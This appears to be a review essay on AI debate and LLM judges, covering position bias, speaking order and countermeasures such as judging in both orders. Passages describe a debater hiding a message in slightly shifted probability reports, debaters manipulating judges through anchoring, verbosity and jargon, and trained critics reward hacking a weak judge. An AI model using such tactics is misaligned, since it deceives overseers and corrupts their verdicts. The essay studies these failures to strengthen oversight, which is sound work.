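5. Training can find that strategy by having a system debate copies of itself. The judge's verdicts supply the reward, so training also rewards anything that exploits a regular error by the judge.

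Irving and colleagues support debate with a proof from complexity theory. They show that optimal debate before an efficient judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the prime numbers up to an enormous limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

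Alice gains nothing from presentation when the judge only does some addition and tests one number. But the theorem allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem. A judge whose verdict depends on the order of the arguments can be just as efficient, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover that judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate formally and defines a debate's error as the gap between its outcome and the true answer. It treats the judge as a fixed setting of the game and leaves the judge's reasoning largely unexamined.

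Irving and colleagues worried about one human weakness, belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They expected the best debaters to try to influence this bias, which would help if it is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise. Similarly, an opponent helps with order effects if undoing a misleading arrangement is easier than creating one.

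### When an opponent cancels the effect

Debaters can respond to how their opponents arrange the evidence, but a consultant has no opponent. In Pennington and Hastie's experiment with a murder case, the effects of story order largely canceled out when both sides' evidence was in that order.

Debate cancels the effect of arrangement only if the opponent has the same evidence, enough room to present it and equal knowledge of the judge. Suppose, using the odds form of belief updating, that the evidence alone gives odds of 2 to 1 that the judge picks the correct answer, a probability of 67 percent, and that a skilful arrangement multiplies a side's odds by 3. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer cuts the odds of a correct verdict to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 percent. In a debate where both sides arrange their evidence equally well, the two factors of 3 cancel and the probability returns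 to 67 percent. If only the dishonest debater knows which arrangement works, the probability stays at 40 percent.

Skill cannot cancel the advantage of a position in the debate, such as speaking last, because only one side can hold it. If the correct side starts with 2 to 1 odds of winning, or 67 percent, and speaking last doubles a side's odds, the correct side wins 80 percent of the time when it speaks last and 50 percent when it speaks first. The average is 65 percent, close to the original 67, but the verdict in any one case depends heavily on who spoke last.

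The last speaker in a debate has two possible advantages. They can reply without being answered, and their speech is the one the judge has read most recently. In simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's current speech. This removes the advantage in replying, but the judge still reads one speech before the other, so any advantage from being read last remains.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper happens to isolate the advantage in replying. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. These are the honest program's win rates:

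| | Honest program moves first | Honest program moves second |
|---|---|---|
| **4 pixels, liar can change its claim** | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| **4 pixels, liar must commit to a digit** | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| **6 pixels, liar can change its claim** | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| **6 pixels, liar must commit to a digit** | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The judge received all the revealed pixels at once as a picture, so no pixel came first or last. The benefit of moving second came entirely from choosing a pixel after seeing the opponent's choice. D'Agostino and Seidmann proved a similar result for trials. Making the liar commit to one digit in advance cut the benefit of moving second from 14–17 percentage points to about 3.

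### Correct verdicts and permitted presentations

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when debate leads the judge to the right verdict, the debaters can still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can pick evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The overseer then gets the right answer about safety but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, a question nobody debated.

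Holland and colleagues prove that a debater has some freedom in what it reports in a debate about a long computation. One debater reports the probability of each next step. If the opponent challenges a report, the judge checks it by sampling. Because sampling is imprecise, the judge has to tolerate small errors. A debater can use that tolerance to send a hidden message by shifting every report slightly up if some unrelated fact is true and slightly down if it is false.

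If each shift has size Δ and the computation has *T* steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T*, until the transcript reveals the fact. The shifts must be tiny to keep the debater's chance of winning almost unchanged. In the least demanding case that the proof covers, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ² × *T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. This is a rough guide because the proof does not specify the constants, but it suggests that the leak matters mainly for very long computations.

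Letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a run of steps partly fixes the problem. A debater who reports honestly on a true claim then still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while one whose shifts are large enough to show up in the average wins less than 1 percent.

The proofs concern reported probabilities, but the same gap exists for the order of evidence. If every order of a set of true statements leads to the correct verdict, a rule that requires correct verdicts still lets the debater choose the order that best serves some other purpose. This could happen even if the flip rate were zero, because the flip rate counts only changes in the verdict that the researcher asked for.

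### The experiments of 2024

The first large tests with language models in every role used systems that are now several generations old. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds and could show verified quotations. These are the percentages of correct verdicts with the most persuasive debaters and consultants:

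| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing. More persuasive consultants made the AI judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. An opponent therefore more than offset the harm from extra persuasiveness. But the versions differed in quotations, wording and order together, so the result can't be attributed to any one of these.

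Khan and colleagues had the AI judges decide each debate in both orders, and swapping the debaters' places could greatly change a judge's accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias under every protocol, while human judges had little bias when they read a debate or a consultancy. The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo to be about 50 percent confident whenever the swap reversed its verdict. Its confidence tended to be lower in those cases, but in 25 percent of cases it reversed itself and was more than 98 percent confident both times.

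The human judges made 161 mistakes in 953 verdicts, and the researchers read the transcripts to find out why. In 74 percent of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 67 percent of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained a decisive one. Both problems concern which evidence reached the judge. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. The order of the evidence may have contributed to some of these errors, but the researchers did not code for it.

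In another test, AI judges were more accurate when debaters could only show quotations than when they could also argue. Debaters limited to quotations could still choose which ones to show and when. For these judges, the debaters' arguments apparently did more harm to accuracy than the selection and timing of quotations.

Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the AI could choose which answer to defend, judges caught its wrong choices more often in debate than in consultancy. However, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

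To measure position bias, they scored a choice of the first answer as 1 and of the second as 2. The correct answer was equally likely to be in either place, so an unbiased judge should average 1.5. Many judges departed from 1.5, more so in debate than under the other protocols. Using both orders reduced the variance of this average but did not change the average itself or significantly affect accuracy. The researchers concluded that putting the answers in random order is enough.

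The studies' designs plausibly explain why these results differ from Khan's. When Khan and colleagues used a single order, they always listed the correct answer first, so a preference for either position directly raised or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues randomized the single order. To reverse the order, Khan and colleagues kept each debate and changed only its presentation, whereas Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate, which mixes the effect of order with the effect of new arguments.

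Randomizing the order is enough for a researcher who wants a fair average over many questions. But an overseer deciding whether to approve one action gets a single verdict, and the random order may have determined it.

Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were about equally accurate whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or the second could read the first one's speech before replying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided turn-by-turn debate, citing earlier evidence that it can favor the second speaker. Both findings could be true, because judges could favor the second speaker without being less accurate on average.

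### Four detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether presentation can sway human judges even when an opponent can reply. Language models debated four detective stories with known solutions, one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal.

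Every story had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulation in its accusation and rebuttal, for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict. The last column gives the average shift in verdicts toward the side that used each manipulation:

| Manipulation | What changed in the speeches | Shift (percentage points) |
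|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An early point becomes the reference point for later arguments | 9.2 |
| Verbosity | The side adds another reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 |
| Jargon | Ordinary facts appear in technical or legal language | 7.2 |
| Fallacies | The reasoning contains a logical error, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 |
| **All four together** | | **8.6** |

The side that spoke first won 66.9 percent of verdicts when it used a manipulation and 49.7 percent when its opponent did, a gap of 17 points. The overall shift is half that gap and is statistically reliable, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points.

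None of the four manipulations had a significant effect on its own. Anchoring comes closest to pure rearrangement, because the debater leads with one reason and returns to it in the rebuttal. Only 74 people judged an anchored debate, and the interval for its effect runs from −2.4 to 20.4 points. The anchored speeches also contained new phrases presenting that reason as the starting point, so even a reliable effect would not show that order alone had changed the verdicts.

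The researchers also had six language models judge each manipulated debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. But a dishonest debater could do the same screening in private. Liu and colleagues did not test the rejected debates on people, so it is unclear how well the models' reactions predicted human ones.

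The first speaker won 70.8 percent of the plain debates, slightly more than when it used a manipulation. The manipulations therefore appear to have helped only the second speaker, whereas the model behind the 8.6-point figure assumes that they help both sides equally. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this pattern may be partly due to chance, but it is a reason not to apply the 8.6-point average to both speakers.

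Most judges could not identify the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55 percent of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, compared with 49 percent of those who had read a plain one. Only 30 percent of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side. These judges had sided with it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but people may also be quicker to call a side biased once they have ruled against it.

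### Speaking order in the detective debates

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an order effect free of confounding, because that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But the speaking order never changed within a story, so differences between the two pairs of stories could also explain the gap.

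The next table compares the four. The human percentages cover only people who explained their verdicts. The readers' column comes from the website that published the stories. It shows the culprit's lead over the innocent suspect, counting each suspect's "guilty" votes minus their "innocent" votes.

| Story | Correct side spoke | Human judges correct | AI judges correct, plain debate | Culprit's lead among readers |
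|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | first | 72% | 3 of 6 | 1,431 |
| Diamond necklace | first | 66% | 2 of 6 | 146 |
| Leprechaun's trophy | second | 51% | 5 of 6 | 1,397 |
| Missing briefcase | second | 29% | 3 of 6 | 443 |

The correct side spoke first in both of the stories that people found easiest to judge. Even if speaking order had no effect, this would happen in one out of six random assignments. The reported p-value, below 0.001, assumes that 369 people each provide independent evidence about order, but order varied only between four stories.

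The readers' votes give some support for a real first-speaker advantage. Readers of the full stories found the quarterback and the trophy about equally easy, yet the debate judges did much better on the quarterback, where the correct side spoke first. The readers' votes were closest on the necklace, but the judges did better on it than on the briefcase. The AI judges, however, were right more often when the correct side spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts) than when it spoke first (5 of 12). A first-speaker advantage would also contradict the recency effect that Engel and colleagues found in their theft case.

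The effect of speaking order would be unusually easy to test in these debates. The two sides wrote their accounts and accusations independently, and each rebuttal answers an accusation from the previous stage, so the researchers could swap the two speeches within each stage without changing a word. With both versions of all four stories, they could separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

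### Whether judges correct themselves

Debate might still be worthwhile if it helps judges abandon their mistakes. Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before and after they read a debate or a consultancy. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy.

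The debate group's improvement is statistically reliable. The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it appears, because the debate group started below 50 percent and had more room to improve. The two final scores differ by about nine points, which chance could produce in groups of fewer than a hundred people.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall may be due to chance. When the researchers first gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. When they gave it a true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 percent. The debates therefore moved this judge slightly further toward what it already believed, which resembles the belief bias that Irving and colleagues feared in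 humans. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a false belief, its accuracy instead rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

Carro and colleagues used both orders of every debate, so position bias should not have distorted these averages.

A judge that cannot resolve a debate could still report that it is uncertain. Michael and colleagues argued that debate remains useful if judges avoid being confidently wrong, so they asked their judges for probabilities. The evidence on whether judges avoid confident errors is inconsistent. In Carro's experiments, people were right 61 percent of the time overall after reading a debate, but 75 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. In the detective debates, people who reported the highest levels of confidence were right less than half the time. An overseer who accepted only confident verdicts would therefore have done well in Carro's experiments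 and badly in the detective debates. The topics and debates differed too much to say why the results diverged.

### Judges who check the critic's claims

How the judge handles an objection may matter more than who speaks last. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so it could check the critic's claims.

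In three of the five pairs, debate improved the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with letting the proposer argue alone. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, debate made no reliable difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken and summarized its disagreement as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis.

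On these problems, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference once the judges had the solution and the critic's objection. It is reasonable to guess that a judge working through a claimed counterexample also depends less on where the claim appears in the transcript, but the study did not reorder the material to test this. Many cases that overseers face also have no counterexample to work through.

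### Debaters trained to win

In all of these experiments, the debaters followed instructions or the researchers selected their best arguments, whereas the theory is about debaters that learn from the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the only reward. They compared this with training in which a critic, played by the same model, argued that each solution was wrong.

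Without the critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last figures.

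This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. The paper concludes that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training without some restriction on the players. It also describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

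Length is a matter of presentation, and the judge consistently favored it, so debaters learned to use it during training. They could learn a useful order of evidence in the same way, but only if they control that order. If software assigns the first and second places at random, a judge's preference for one place adds noise to the rewards, and debaters can't learn to take the better place. But debaters choose the order of points within their own speeches, so training would reward any advantage from that order and they would learn to use it.

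An opponent might not cancel out what the other side learns. The same model played both roles in this experiment, yet the preference for length benefited the critic far more than the solver. The critic always spoke last in the two-turn version, so it could also learn to write for that position. In further runs with an even weaker judge, the solver exploited the judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. The reply gave the judge new arguments and gave the solver the last word, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

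None of the studies reported here tests whether a debater can learn to sway a judge through arrangement alone. Khan and colleagues selected arguments that differed in content and wording, Liu and colleagues told the debaters which manipulation to use, and Kenton and colleagues observed a critic that learned to write at greater length. A test of arrangement alone would fix the items of evidence and their wording, let a debater choose only their order, and reward it when the judge decides in its favor. If the debater's orders then won more often than random ones on new cases, it would have learned to sway the judge through arrangement. Repeating the test with an opponent who can reorder the same items would measure how much of that advantage debate removes.

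## Trials of countermeasures

An opposing debater protects a judge from a slanted arrangement of evidence only indirectly. It is more direct to have the judge decide the same case in both orders and compare the verdicts.

### Judging in both orders

The usual rule, which the MT-Bench study introduced, is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the same option wins both times. Otherwise the result is a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that the rule filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. For the most order-sensitive judge in that study, the rule would leave fewer than 40% of comparisons with a winner. A more lenient version also accepts an option that wins in one order and ties in the other, but it doesn't resolve cases where a different option wins in each order.

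A small example shows why. Suppose a judge scores the claimant's case from 0 to 1, finds for the claimant above 0.5, and always shifts the score by 0.1 toward whichever side it reads first:

| | Claimant first | Claimant last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.65 (wins) | 0.45 (loses) | 0.55 |
| Case 2 | 0.55 (wins) | 0.35 (loses) | 0.45 |

Averaging the judge's scores across the two arrangements of the evidence removes its lean exactly. But an overseer who receives only the verdicts sees one win and one loss in each case, and so can't tell the cases apart. Even the averaged score is only the judge's opinion, which may be wrong, since the claimant may deserve to win both cases or neither.

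This matters less for totals. In the earlier example of 100 disputes, averaging over the two orders gives the claimant 50 wins with either judge, whether the flips are even or lopsided. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes a similar argument about rankings of AI systems. Position bias is strongest when two answers are close, and a wrong verdict between two nearly equal systems barely changes the ranking. But an overseer deciding whether to approve a single action needs that particular verdict to be right. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses AI judges to compare research ideas, reports order-sensitive comparisons separately because an average would hide that the judge could not resolve them.

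Judging in both orders has brought modest gains in accuracy. In *Joint Consistency* (2026), a method for choosing among AI solutions to mathematics problems, judging in both orders added 0.22 percentage points to an accuracy of about 97 percent. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, compared nine remedies on five judges. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, using both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points, but this was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Combining both orders with written reasoning and a scoring rubric added more, 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. But Claude Sonnet 4 gained 7.3 points from written reasoning alone, so much of its improvement did not depend on the second order.

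Soumik's judges also had little position bias to remove. When they compared two identical answers, the win rates of the two positions differed by at most 4 percentage points, although this is an easy test because a judge can see that the answers match. Format had a much larger effect. Four of the five judges preferred answers formatted in Markdown to the same content in plain prose, by 40 to 76 points. Two people who checked 30 of these pairs chose Markdown only 57 percent of the time on average. Swapping the order of the answers can't remove the judges' preference, because the formatting moves with the answer.

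### Estimating the lean and subtracting it

With enough comparisons, a researcher can estimate how strongly a judge favors answers in one position and correct for it. Like *BayesJudge*, *DIAL* gives each judge a position factor, which multiplies an answer's odds of winning when it appears first and divides them when it appears second. *DIAL* then ranks the answers by their odds without this factor.

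Averaging the judge's probabilities from the two orders gives a different result. Suppose an answer's odds on merit are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent, and the judge's order factor is 9. The odds become 27 to 1 (96 percent) when the answer comes first and 1 to 3 (25 percent) when it comes second. The average probability is 61 percent, so averaging gets the direction of the judge's preference right but understates its strength.

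*DIAL* can estimate a judge's position bias without seeing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named answer comes first each time. Multiplying the odds that the judge picks the first answer in each comparison cancels the answers' merits and leaves the position factor cubed. The researchers tested the method on verdicts from five order-sensitive judges, using data in which 95 percent of the comparisons had the same side first. When they added eight artificial judges that voted purely by position, a simpler method that pooled the verdicts without accounting for order became much less accurate, while *DIAL* remained stable.

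Ignoring order can also make a judge look less able to recognize a better answer than it is. *OSCAR* (2026), another correction for rankings, examined eight judges. An earlier method had estimated their sensitivity to differences between answers, and the judges with the lowest estimates were almost exactly the ones with the largest gaps between first and second place. Some of what the earlier method measured as low sensitivity may therefore have been position bias.

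*DIAL* also uses a small set of human comparisons to adjust the ranking, because a judge without position bias can still disagree with people. Its main weakness against an organizer is that it assumes a single position factor for each judge, although a judge's position bias can change with the kind of task. It also estimates preferences across many comparisons, so it is less useful to an overseer judging one unusual case.

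### Too many orders to try

A set of *n* items can be arranged in *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orders. Two answers therefore have only 2 orders, but three documents have 6, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. At one second per verdict, a judge would need 42 days to judge a ten-document file in every order.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* balances positions instead of testing all 120 orders of a rubric's five score descriptions. It uses 10 orders, which put each description in each place exactly twice. This cancels a constant preference for certain places, but it may not cancel the influence of one item on how the judge reads the next. For example, rotating a file of five documents from ABCDE to BCDEA and so on puts every document in every place, but B immediately follows A in four of the five orders. If A makes B look less credible, the average will still include that effect. Random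 orders, such as those Bounite and Iklassov draw with a secret key, avoid this fixed pattern but cover only a sample of the possible orders.

### Fixed orders and order-blind models

Sorting every file by one fixed rule is simpler than using keyed orders, but it leaves whatever bias the chosen order produces. *Set-LLM* (2025) instead changes the model itself. It replaces one-way attention and the usual numbering of tokens with versions that treat the items as an unordered set, and proves that the model then gives the same output for every order. Overseers can't make these changes to a commercial model that they can access only over the internet. The guarantee also covers only consistency, so the model can still give the same wrong verdict in every order.

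A model that ignores order will also miss information that order carries, as it does in a conversation. *RoToR* (2025) therefore runs both an ordinary model and one that ignores order, and uses their confidence to choose between them. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, this made answers less dependent on order without lowering performance. But confidence is an imperfect guide to whether order matters, so in a disputed case the overseer may prefer to decide in advance which parts of the file have no meaningful order.

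### Interleaving two answers

An early remedy changed the layout of the answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, cut each answer into three segments of similar length, always at the end of a sentence. The judge then read the first segment of each answer, then the second of each, then the third. If swapping the order of the answers still changed the verdict, the software searched for cuts that put similar content side by side and asked the judge again.

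Six judges were tested on 11,520 comparisons. When the judges only had to choose the better answer, Claude 2's consistency rose from 28 to 83 percent and GPT-4's from 93 to 97 percent. When GPT-4 answered on a scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, its consistency rose only from 61.5 to 63.5 percent. Part of the gain may come from repetition, because the software tried a second layout only when the first did not produce matching verdicts.

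Agreement with people also rose for two models, though the test covered just 80 questions. A panel of five experts agreed with GPT-3.5 on 55 percent of them before the change and 64 percent after it. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 60 to 65 percent, while agreement with Qwen stayed at 35 percent. Coding questions produced the largest share of the remaining failures, probably because code is hard to cut into independent pieces. Legal arguments that build toward a conclusion might cause failures for the same reason.

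### Using the strength of each verdict

The two cases in the table of scores had the same verdicts but different scores. Language models produce scores of this kind, since they assign a probability to each possible verdict before choosing one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether those probabilities help when the two orders lead to different verdicts.

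Llama-3.1-8B judged pairs of answers in both orders, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. Taking the likeliest verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7 percent accuracy on a set of human-labeled comparisons. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking the likeliest verdict gave 73.1 percent. Ties earned half a point, so the averaged probabilities must have pointed to the better answer well over half the time when the two methods gave different results. Averaging therefore recovers some information about which of two conflicting verdicts is right. But Llama-3.1-8B is a small model with a strong position bias. In a similar comparison without the tie option, averaging first raised GPT-4o's accuracy by one percentage point or less.

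A judge's probabilities can also help identify which verdicts need a second opinion. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) studied JEV, a cheap judge that outputs only a probability for each allowed verdict. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 95 of its 1,850 verdicts, and only 3 of those had a probability of 0.9 or more. The researchers accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other comparisons to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new comparisons, this combination sent 31 percent to GPT-6 Astra, was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41 percent as much. On two harder sets, it matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but had to send 74 percent of comparisons to the stronger judge.

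An overseer would have to check that confidence works this way for its own judge. In the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes almost certain of both of two contradictory verdicts. JEV's confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer was written in the more elaborate style, which an advocate can easily adopt.

### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

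Asking an AI judge to reason in writing can make its probabilities nearly useless. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o chose between two answers, written reasoning reduced the average spread of its verdict probabilities from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that reasoning made severe position bias more common.

Xu (2026) encountered the same problem in *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of how judges handle conflicting evidence. In 279 responses, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.99998 to the verdict it wrote. The verdict only repeated a conclusion the model had already stated in its reasoning.

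Written reasoning can still improve the verdict itself, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 in Soumik's tests. But its effect on position bias differed between models in the biology experiments, so an overseer has to test it on the judge being used. The overseer may also have to choose between an explanation and a usable measure of the judge's doubt.

### Judging from a saved record

Listing the evidence before deciding might protect a judge from the effects of arrangement, since it would weigh its own orderly notes. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a strict version of this using two separate requests. In the first, the judge read both answers and wrote down the relevant evidence without naming a winner. In the second, it saw only that record and gave a verdict.

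Singh compared this "evidence lock" with three other methods. In the standard method, the judge read both answers and decided. In the structured method, it listed criteria and evidence and decided in the same request, with the answers still in view. In the "pointwise lock", it assessed each answer separately and then compared the two saved assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged 1,500 comparisons in both orders with every method, for a total of 24,000 verdicts. These are the results in percent, rounded:

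| Method | Agreement with people: Claude | Agreement with people: GPT-5 | Changed with order: Claude | Changed with order: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75 | 76 | 11 | 8 |
| Structured | 76 | 76 | 9 | 8 |
| Evidence lock | 72 | 70 | 19 | 16 |
| Pointwise lock | 67 | 69 | 19 | 13 |

Both locks made the judges worse on both measures. Agreement was lower than with the standard method in all six combinations of judge and dataset. Claude used more than three times as many output tokens with the evidence lock as with the standard method, and more than five times as many with the pointwise lock. Listing the evidence with the answers still in view made no reliable difference.

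Singh attributes this to distinctions that the record leaves out and the judge can no longer recover. A separate analysis of Claude's explanations supports this. Under the standard method, 73 percent of them included the consideration that human raters had found decisive, compared with 65 percent under the evidence lock. But the rise in order effects may be partly noise, because neither judge gives identical answers to identical requests, and a method with two or three requests has more chances to vary. Singh also changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show that removing the answers caused the worse results. Overseers can still keep a record for later audit, provided the judge also sees the original material.

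### Overruling evidence the judge has listed

Xu tested a milder version in which the judge kept the original evidence. The material was 150 factual claims that annotators had labeled as having conflicting evidence. Judges could answer that a claim was supported, refuted or conflicting, or that there was not enough evidence. Xu counted how often they picked a side anyway, first normally and then after the judge had listed the evidence for and against. The last two columns show the cost, the share of 100 one-sided claims that the judges wrongly called conflicting:

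| Judge | Picked a side | Picked a side after listing | Wrongly called conflicting | Wrongly called conflicting after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 18% | 13% |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges, but at best it corrected only about half of their original errors. GPT-5.6 Terra improved mostly by answering "conflicting" more often. It missed 17 fewer cases where that was the right answer, but gave it wrongly in 11 more.

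Many of the remaining errors contradicted the judge's own list of evidence. When GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side, its list included evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's did in 23 of 33. The lists typically contained two such items. Listing counterevidence evidently did not ensure that it affected the verdict.

A verdict that goes against some of the evidence may still be right, because the evidence on the other side may be stronger. The annotators' labels determine whether these verdicts count as wrong, and those labels are uncertain. Two reviewers who independently checked 20 claims gave the same label to only 10, and there was no claim that both labeled as truly conflicting. Xu also kept the evidence in one order, so the study does not measure order effects, but it does give reason to doubt that a list would correct them.

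Clear instructions reduced one-sided verdicts more than the listing step did. The judges' normal prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and included an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to one side. When Xu cut this prompt to the four labels with brief definitions, the judges picked a side on 59 to 64 percent of the conflicting claims, an increase of 15 to 38 percentage points. The detailed prompt did not produce more false reports of conflict than the short one.

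Xu also found a weakness in majority voting. A panel of three older judges picked a side on 28 of the 150 claims. In 13 of the 27 cases with complete votes, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to pick a side. An overseer who takes the majority verdict across several orderings of the evidence may discard warnings in the same way. Calling a claim conflicting whenever any panel member did so reduced these errors from 19 to 10 percent of claims, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78 to 67 percent.

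### Training for consistency across orders

Developers can also train a judge to give the same verdict whichever order two answers appear in. The reward must also depend on correctness, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be consistent even when that answer was wrong. According to *MJ1* (2026), this idea dates from 2025, when a judge called J1 was rewarded for choosing the correct answer in both orders. *MJ1* applies the same reward to judging images and text together, and *FairJudge* (2026) rewards verdicts that stay stable across different ways of running an evaluation.

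The results suggest that specialized training can help but often doesn't. *JudgePanel* (2026) compared judges on four benchmarks and found that most models trained specifically for judging still had position bias. The paper's own judge was the most consistent on all four, ahead of models five times its size. For other models, consistency and correctness still differed widely. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-70B made the same choice after the answers swapped positions in 74 percent of comparisons, but its "stable accuracy" was only 35 percent.

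Training the judge, unlike judging each case twice, adds no computation when the judge is in use. But it requires examples with known correct answers, which are scarce for the difficult cases where overseers most need help. A judge rewarded for reaching the same verdict on two answers in either order may also still be affected by the order of documents in a file of ten.

### Aids for human judges

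A person can't forget a case and read it again in another order. The best-tested alternative is to change when people give their judgment, but experiments with auditors and mock jurors gave mixed results, and training has a poor record too.

Most other aids are still proposals. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) collected possible remedies for people who interpret the output of machine-learning systems. Their suggestions for the workplace include group decisions, personal accountability and planned pauses. They took these from research in other fields, especially medicine, and write that experiments on machine learning are still needed. They also suggest using frequencies such as "80 out of 100" instead of percentages, because people made fewer errors of judgment with frequencies in psychological experiments.

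A warning about order effects would be hard to act on because people rarely notice them, as with the code reviewers in Fregnan's experiment. A checklist that requires a response to every file might help those reviewers more. It would probably do little to reduce the recency effect in Engel's theft case, where participants already had to go through every item.

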